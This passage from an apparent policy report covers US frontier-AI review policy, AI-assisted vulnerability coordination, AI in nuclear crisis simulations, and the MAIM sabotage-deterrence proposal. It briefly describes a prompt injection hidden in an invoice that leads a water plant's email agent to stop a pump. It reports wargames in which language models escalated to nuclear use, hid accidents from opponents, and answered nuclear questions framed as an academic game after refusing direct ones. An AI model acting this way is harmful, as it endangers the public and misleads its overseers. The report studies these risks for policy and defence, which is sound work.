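| Which dangers count? | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and comparable risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| How does a developer know? | From a published definition and an interim computing threshold | By asking the government |
| What must the developer do? | Report to the government | Nothing; participation is voluntary |

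A cyber test has a clear advantage over a computing threshold, because a model trained cheaply may be better at hacking than one that cost ten times as much. But a model that was poor at hacking and gave excellent advice on making a pathogen would not count as covered. Developers also have little chance to dispute a result. The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies and that the record behind a determination is classified.

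### Thirty days of voluntary access

Under section 3(b), a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. The public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to selected power companies on 1 March, government access could begin on 30 January. After 1 March, the power companies could spend weeks repairing their systems before anyone else obtained the model.

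The 30-day limit was a compromise. Trump pulled an earlier draft in May, partly over concerns about its longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the eight weeks after the order the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and that OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises and leaves export-control law untouched, so a company might volunteer because it fears what the government could do under other laws. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,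 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Outsiders cannot judge the framework because the White House has kept it confidential. Officials completed it by the beginning of August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, as of September neither the government nor the companies had to publish test results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

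De Mooy accepts that reviewing these models before release is reasonable. She objects to secret rules, because export controls have long combined published thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, with classified assessment methods. Officials could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable safety test to hide. Instead, it says, the government gains a head start in cyber offence and defence, which any government would want to keep private. This is a good argument for concealing what the tests find, but it doesn't explain why developers shouldn't be able to learn in advance which capabilities count or how long a decision will take.

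Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, an attacker could use an exempt model, or a foreign one with published weights, and the review would delay that attacker only while those models remain less capable than the vetted ones.

The government's civilian testing body is poorly placed to fill the gaps. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some outside checks may come from an accord, also voluntary, that six technology companies signed with Trump in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, describes promises to hire external auditors by the end of the year and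 to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order deals with the flaws that capable models find. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks, to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026.

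The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, find and confirm them, and help decide which to repair first and how to distribute the repairs. If two AI companies independently find the same flaw in the chlorine controller, the clearinghouse can match the reports, confirm the flaw, and rank it above a bug that only crashes a display. The manufacturer then writes a patch, and CISA can warn the plants. Without coordination, the manufacturer might receive hundreds of unconfirmed reports and start with the wrong one.

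The last step, repairing the flaws, may be the hardest. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A small water utility may have to wait for a contractor, or for a week when it can safely stop the pumps. Section 2(c) directs CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", but a tool that finds more flaws is of limited use to a utility that cannot repair the ones it already knows about.

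The clearinghouse also creates a new target, since a list of unrepaired flaws in national infrastructure would be very valuable to a hostile state. SC Media reported at the launch that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that the main legal protections for companies sharing such information would lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them.

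Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order's measures address AI as a weapon much more than as a target. None of them deals with an accidental failure of the dosing model, and in that respect the order is narrower than the 2024 DHS scheme. However, the order's access programme gives the government a chance to see a dangerous model before attackers can use it, which DHS lacked.

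### Guidance on AI agents

On 1 May, a month before the order, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide issued with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide covers more of the risks that fall between attack and accident than the order does. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the guide is for developers, vendors and operators, and that infrastructure and defence organisations increasingly use agents to automate their work.

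The guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, so one agent's output can become an instruction to another. The law firm Reed Smith explains that each agent has its own language model, inputs, tools, permissions and memory, and can take actions such as editing files or filling in forms.

At the water plant, one agent might read suppliers' emails, a second order chemicals and a third schedule the pumps. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice that causes the first agent to tell the third to stop a pump. The same thing could happen by accident if the first agent misread a delivery notice. Limiting the email agent's permissions so that a person must approve anything it sends to the scheduling agent would prevent both. But the document is guidance, so it doesn't legally prohibit a plant from giving its email agent control of the pumps.

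### The statement of 2 December 2026

By the end of the year, AI had raised doubts about a more basic protection, the cryptography that infrastructure companies use to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If an attacker could forge the digital signature on a command to the chlorine controller, the controller would accept it as genuine. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA said jointly that US companies had disclosed AI discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use.

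The agencies used "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for artificial intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to make the change, and the new term has the same legal meaning for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but called on government and industry to upgrade quickly. They promised to bring AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators together to harden their systems. They also expected criminals and hostile states to use AI. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement gave no deadlines or technical requirements and did not identify the cryptography affected, so a utility could not tell which equipment to replace first.

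The NSA was more specific that day in a separate advisory for national security systems. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and advised agencies to isolate and monitor systems they could not upgrade immediately. The two messages caused some confusion. Experts quoted in Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt new algorithms quickly.

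The warnings are compatible given how long each system has to last. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them when better methods exist, so a military secret that must last thirty years is already exposed. A water treatment plant's week-old chlorine readings are worthless to spies, but its equipment could become vulnerable, because a controller installed this year may still be accepting signed commands in 2040, when attackers might be able to forge them.

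The White House had announced more practical help a week earlier. CISA had hired more than 200 people for critical roles and expected to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The report also mentions CI Fortify, a CISA programme that helps operators keep essential services running during major disruptions. CI Fortify may do more about faulty AI than the order does, because a plant that can treat water by hand can keep running no matter why its computers failed.

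### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Another proposal is to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, or as a distinct part of the information technology sector. The president could do this without a new statute. Under a 2021 law, the secretary of homeland security reviews the list of sectors and recommends changes to the president.

Designation would give AI companies a lead agency to assess the sector's risks, share threat intelligence and help during an attack. Companies that voluntarily told the government about their weaknesses could more easily claim protection under a 2002 law, which exempts such information from public-records requests and limits its use in lawsuits. AI companies might also have to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, because a 2022 law directs CISA to write reporting rules for organisations in the critical sectors. Designation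 would not require AI companies to get a licence, meet a safety standard or keep a hospital's AI service running. Congress would have to pass a law to impose any of those requirements, unless an agency already had the power under an existing one.

One precedent is election systems, which DHS designated as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election. Some state officials feared a federal takeover, but states continued to run elections and could choose whether to accept federal help.

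The best argument for designation is that responsibility for AI is split among several agencies. The NSA decides which models are covered, the Treasury and CISA share the clearinghouse, and the Commerce Department has the civilian testers. None of them is clearly responsible for assessing what would happen to water, hospitals and banks if a widely used model stopped working. Foreign intelligence services also have strong reasons to steal advanced models, and a lead agency could help developers defend them.

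One objection to making AI a new critical infrastructure sector is that AI is a technique, found in both chlorine controllers and photo filters, whereas the statute protects particular systems and assets whose loss would be debilitating. The new sector would also partly duplicate the information technology sector, which already includes cloud services and data centres. Another objection is secrecy, because a developer might disclose a dangerous fault to the government under the 2002 law without the utilities that use its model ever hearing of it. Large AI companies could also use their new status to argue for subsidies or for priority when electricity is short.

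The election precedent suggests that designation is not the first step towards licensing that opponents of AI regulation may fear. The precedent should worry supporters of regulation more, because a label that leaves everything voluntary could give the impression that the problem has been dealt with. The comparison with Australia is misleading because the Australian law that Good Ancestors wants to extend imposes duties on infrastructure owners, whereas the American designation mostly gives access to help.

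A narrower option fits the statute better. The 2024 presidential memorandum told CISA to identify individual organisations whose failure would have national effects, and an AI supplier could qualify if enough hospitals or power companies could not operate without it. The government would then protect a service because people need it, whether or not it uses AI. The company behind the chlorine model would probably be too small to qualify, and the EPA would still lack a clear power to make anyone test the model.

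## Crisis simulations: how AI advice could lead states to escalate

Critical systems include military decision-making. AI can contribute to a mistake in a nuclear crisis without controlling any weapon, by affecting what leaders know, how much time they think they have and which options they consider.

### How a precaution could turn into a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, one northern and one southern, are in a border dispute. The southern state keeps some of its nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. Fearing an attack, it drives twelve of the trucks from their base into a forest. The northern state has an AI system that sorts satellite images and intercepted radio traffic. Within minutes the system reports that the southern state is preparing to launch.

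The value of that report depends on the system's accuracy and on how likely a real launch preparation was before the alarm. Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of real launch preparations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless movements. In a quiet year, perhaps one movement in 1,000 is a real preparation. The chance that an alarm is correct is then 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01998), or about 5 per cent. If the northern generals believe war is near and put the figure at one in ten, the same calculation gives 85 per cent. Interpreting an alarm from any warning system requires a starting estimate like this. Here it is a judgement about the other government's intentions, which people are likely to judge badly in a crisis.

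Staff may also stop questioning the system. Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that decision-support tools can make people complacent, and finds this even more troubling than aggressive advice from a model. An officer who has watched the system track convoys correctly for a year may accept its next report without checking it.

Speed adds to the pressure. If analysts once needed six hours to find the trucks, a faster system should free those hours for checking. But the northern commander is reluctant to use them because he assumes that the southern state has similar software and will spot his own preparations just as quickly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites the scholar James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

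The northern state now sends its bombers to scattered airfields so that one strike cannot destroy them all. It intends this as a precaution, but the southern state's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack. The southern government cannot tell whether its rival's leaders meant it as a message or just approved a program's recommendation.

The southern government also has to worry about losing its missile trucks. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If the southern leaders think, even wrongly, that AI lets their rival find every truck or disable the network that carries their launch orders, they may give local commanders the power to launch, or fire before they lose the missiles. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that states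 will target the battle networks that connect their rivals' sensors, commanders and weapons, which would give such fears some basis.

### Intended and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is intended when a leader deliberately raises the stakes, for example by threatening a nuclear strike to make the other side withdraw. It is inadvertent when a leader acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the action as escalation, as with the bombers. Puscas's classification for the UN covers both. A hotline could clear up the misunderstanding about the bombers, but it would not stop a leader who wants the other side to feel threatened.

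| Question | A leader follows AI advice to threaten a nuclear strike | Each side's AI misreads the other's precautions |
|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | Peace between the states, and then their people | The same |
| What part does AI play? | Part of a decision system, which may be working as designed | Faulty component of a warning system |
| Who intended the harm? | The leader meant to raise the stakes, though probably not to fight a nuclear war | Nobody |
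| How far does the harm spread? | To allies, and much further if either side uses nuclear weapons | The same |

Most wargames with language models test intended escalation, because researchers ask the model what a state should do next. They do not test whether a model can tell a precaution from a launch preparation in a satellite image, where a mistake could lead to unintended escalation.

### The early wargames

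In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had AI agents running on five commonly available language models play invented countries, and scored how far the agents' actions escalated. According to a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developer had not trained it with human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer.

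In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. For comparison, they had language models simulate the experts' teams. Payne notes that the models were more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both experiments, said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to an American Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. The Decoder reports that she and her team suspect this behavior comes from the training data, because writing about conflict tends to focus on escalation. Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments, so the results are mainly useful as a starting point for later work.

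### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

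On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1000, but the models could not see these values. A single tactical nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450.

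The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also built in accidents. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that made the move knew the change was unintended.

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves.

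Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game and won six of eight.

One of those games pitted GPT-5.2 against Gemini in a scenario where defeat meant the overthrow of the government. The game was due to end after turn 20, and GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.

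| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What the game carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same | The same |
| 18 | Threaten a nuclear strike on enemy forces (350) | Full-scale conventional assault (80) | The same |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same | All-out nuclear attack on cities (1000) |

On turn 18, GPT-5.2 launched a full-scale assault that fell well short of the nuclear threat it had announced. Gemini assessed the threat as a bluff and predicted all-out conventional war for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose nuclear strikes, which its written reasoning described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident then escalated the strikes by three steps, and the game ended.

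Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through, but the moves do not prove that it planned this. On turn 19 its signal matched its choice, and Gemini could not see the signal in time. Still, the sequence shows how a record of empty threats can make a real one hard to recognise.

Accidents, the part of the experiment most relevant to inadvertent escalation, happened in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did, and they treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. In the border crisis, the equivalent would be a northern government that learns its bombers took off by mistake and decides not to tell the other side.

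### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

The accident rule also distorts the results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, points out that accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne also reports this, but still writes in one place that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to wage all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once.

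The 95 per cent figure needs similar care. A nuclear threat is one step below a tactical strike, so an accident could turn a threat into a strike. The figure also appears to count every action numbered 450 or higher, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats. It is a share of games, and a long game gives a model many chances to choose such an action. According to the forum critique, even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

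The scoring and the prompts both favoured escalation. A model that conceded lost ground to any opponent that did not concede at least as much, and unsurprisingly no model conceded. One scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Many people would attack if they believed that, and a model that attacked may only have been acting on the warning it was given.

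In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

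League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game, rather than the disposition of a model, may produce the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to training text that is full of deterrence theory and contains much less about de-escalation. League and Dawson accept that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying these two factors separately.

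Payne's games suggest that the rules only partly explain the escalation. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. The scoring rewarded escalation in both games, so the difference must come largely from the models or from how they reacted to each other.

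It is harder to say whether people would have done better, because Payne's simulation had no human players. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But people who play wargames are not in mortal danger, so they may lack that fear too, and League and Dawson note that games also push human players towards action. A fair comparison would put experts through the same game with the same scoring, though it would still not show how they would behave in a real crisis.

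### Models as advisers

Payne acknowledges that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Asking a model for a recommendation is more realistic, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country was asking for advice and how the question was framed, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

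In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of Payne's games with a deadline, yet it almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. Payne's result is a share of games and Jensen's is a share of answers, so they are different measures, but the contrast fits the suspicion that Payne's deadlines and scoring caused much of the escalation.

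The benchmark also shows that the advice is unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get opposite recommendations. An officer who already favoured a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

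Consistency alone would not make a model safe. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on how the scenario was framed. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the advice was for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do rely on threats of early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of such answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five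 models showed no significant change.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) cast nine models as the strategic adviser to a state that alone had nuclear weapons. Each model chose only the last move, after nine fixed rounds of the crisis, so any difference in its choice came from the language of the exercise. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise in a military planning exercise.

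Both experiments leave out the person who receives the advice. A leader might ignore the model, or give more weight to a threat because a computer also recommended it. The multiple-choice format excludes much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as a private message to the other side or a request for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

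### Could AI steady a crisis instead?

AI could plausibly make war less likely. The northern state's system could compare the twelve trucks with years of earlier movements and show that they usually leave their base when the southern state fears an attack. AI could also give leaders more choices. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, and he settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument. A model might help a staff develop and test such an alternative in an afternoon.

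The models' answers partly support this view. The models found ways out of the crisis in the first two versions of League and Dawson's simulation, and Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. CSIS doubts that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals will change how risky escalation seems to them. It expects AI to help with strategy without fundamentally changing it, and considers it urgent to train officials in what AI can and cannot do.

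Better information helps only if leaders use the time it saves to calm the crisis. A government that detects the trucks six hours sooner can spend those hours calling its rival or preparing an attack. Very few real nuclear crises are available to learn from, so a system that has correctly classified a thousand exercises may still misclassify real preparations for an attack. After the accidents in Payne's simulations, the models could have tried to calm the other side but never did. Staff could instruct a model to always recommend disclosure, but that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

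The forum critique suggests going further and letting an AI system run by a third party veto human decisions to escalate, with no power to start or escalate a conflict itself. This would avoid the danger of a machine launching weapons. But a government would have to trust an outsider's software with its defence, and its enemies might try to trigger the veto just before they attacked. An AI adviser whose job is to argue against each proposed escalation would be easier to accept, because the leader could overrule it.

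### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made a similar commitment. India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026 and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

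In late 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

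Four of those six had already promised that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. One likely reason for their votes is that the resolution covers much more than that decision. Armed forces may want AI to route messages or find faults in a communications network, and may not want other states to supervise how they do it. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States again opposed, but it mainly arranged informal talks in Geneva.

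In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems and command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The US-China statement covers only the last step of a process that AI can influence from the start. In the border crisis, both presidents could keep such a promise by having a person make every decision and still go to war because of a false alarm. The statement does not define human control or cover the software that finds the trucks, estimates the danger and drafts the options. General Assembly resolutions are broader, but they do not bind states.

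A promise of human control is also hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see from outside whether a commander weighed a warning or approved it in ten seconds. Governments may have a reason to leave some doubt about human control. Payne cites research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control. A duty to tell the other side at once about an accidental military move would be easier to check, at least when the move is visible, and would not require either government to reveal its software.

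## The proposal to deter a race for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Two states racing to build a far more capable AI system face what political scientists call a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response then seems to justify the first state's fears. Large data centres can easily set off such a dilemma because outsiders cannot tell whether the computers are being used to develop medicines or missiles.

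A 2025 proposal would restrain such a race by keeping every state's most ambitious AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by its rivals. This could calm the two states or start the war they fear, depending partly on why they are racing.

### A race that neither state wants

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the dilemma. Each of two states can either race for a far more capable AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 10. A state that races loses 4 points for the money it spends and the added risk of accidents and war. If only one races, it gains 6 points from its lead and the other loses 10, because losing independence harms a state more than dominating another benefits it. If both race, neither gains a lead, so each scores 6.

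| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| **State A races** | A 12, B 0 | A 6, B 6 |

State A does better by racing, whatever State B does. It scores 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 6 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race even if neither government is aggressive. Each scores 6, when both could have scored 10 by holding back.

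A smaller lead changes the result. In the table below, the leader gains 3 from a medium lead and the other state loses 5. With a small lead, the leader gains 1 and the other state loses 2.

| Expected lead | Score for racing alone | Score for being left behind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Medium | 9 | 5 | Restraint, if the rival will probably hold back too |
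| Small | 7 | 8 | Restraint, whatever the rival does |

When the lead is medium, a state's best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival to hold back, with a break-even point of 50 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, it averages 7.2 from racing and 7.0 from holding back, so it races. If inspections raise that confidence to 90 per cent, it averages 8.7 from racing and 9.5 from holding back, so it holds back.

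With a large lead, trust is not enough, because a side that cheats on a trusting rival scores 12. Inspectors would have to discover a secret project early enough for the rival to catch up, which would cut the cheat's score to 6. Cheating is no longer the better choice once the chance of early discovery exceeds one in three.

The model leaves out a lot, including private companies, third countries and the many choices between racing and stopping. But it shows that the race depends on the lead each government *expects*, so two states could ruin their relations over a technology that turns out to be much less useful than they thought.

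*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, treats this danger as a separate problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The paper's five problems are decisive new weapons, systemic shifts in power, non-experts who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act with their own agency, and instability.

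A new weapon could give one state a sudden advantage, for example by finding every enemy submarine. AI could also shift power over decades without any weapon, by making one country's economy grow much faster than another's. The pursuit of AGI can cause instability even if nobody achieves it. Mitre and Predd suggest that governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether the first to build it would gain a decisive advantage, could matter as much as the technology. An intelligence agency that looks only for new weapons could therefore fail to notice the danger until after its own government had contributed to it.

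### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the case in which one country gains a large lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no major power would do nothing while a rival built it, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

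They conclude that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival dominance, and that knowing this should discourage states from starting one. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could take increasingly drastic steps:

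1. **Espionage**, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage**, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model or its training data so that it turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. **Open cyberattacks**, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attacks** on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary.
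5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The model for the second step is Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. Chin cites reports that it led Iran to take about 1,000 uranium centrifuges out of service.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they think sabotage would work. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would slow a developer down.

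Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human researchers involved. They expect this to be the most likely route both to a decisive lead and to a loss of control. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain such a lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. Much of the case for MAIM depends on who is right. If Wildeford and Delaney are, the states face something closer to the medium or small lead, and trust or indifference could serve the purpose that sabotage serves in MAIM.

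### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Despite the similar names, the two doctrines ask states to do nearly opposite things.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What brings on the response? | A nuclear attack | A project that looks close to giving a rival dominance |
| What does the response do? | Devastates the attacker's country | Stops or delays the project |
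| What has to survive? | Enough nuclear weapons to strike back | The ability to spy on the project and disrupt it |
| What has to stay vulnerable? | Each side's society | Each side's most ambitious AI projects |

Hiding missiles makes MAD more stable, but hiding or fortifying an AI project makes MAIM less stable, because rivals may conclude that they have to sabotage it before its defenses are complete.

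Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who judge their proposal by the rules of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney argued that a victim might not know who sabotaged it and that retaliation would be unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody learns who did it. They aim to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a safer arrangement that they can verify, a more modest goal than permanent peace.

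To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain what they would do at each stage, link their threats to specific security interests, and keep discussing which activities are unacceptable. They also want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Eventually, AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for confirming where advanced chips are could replace much of the spying and sabotage. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

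### Red lines and messages

Several critics say that MAIM has no usable red lines, meaning clear limits that would trigger sabotage if a state crossed them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is one. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, since two governments could argue for years about whether a system qualified.

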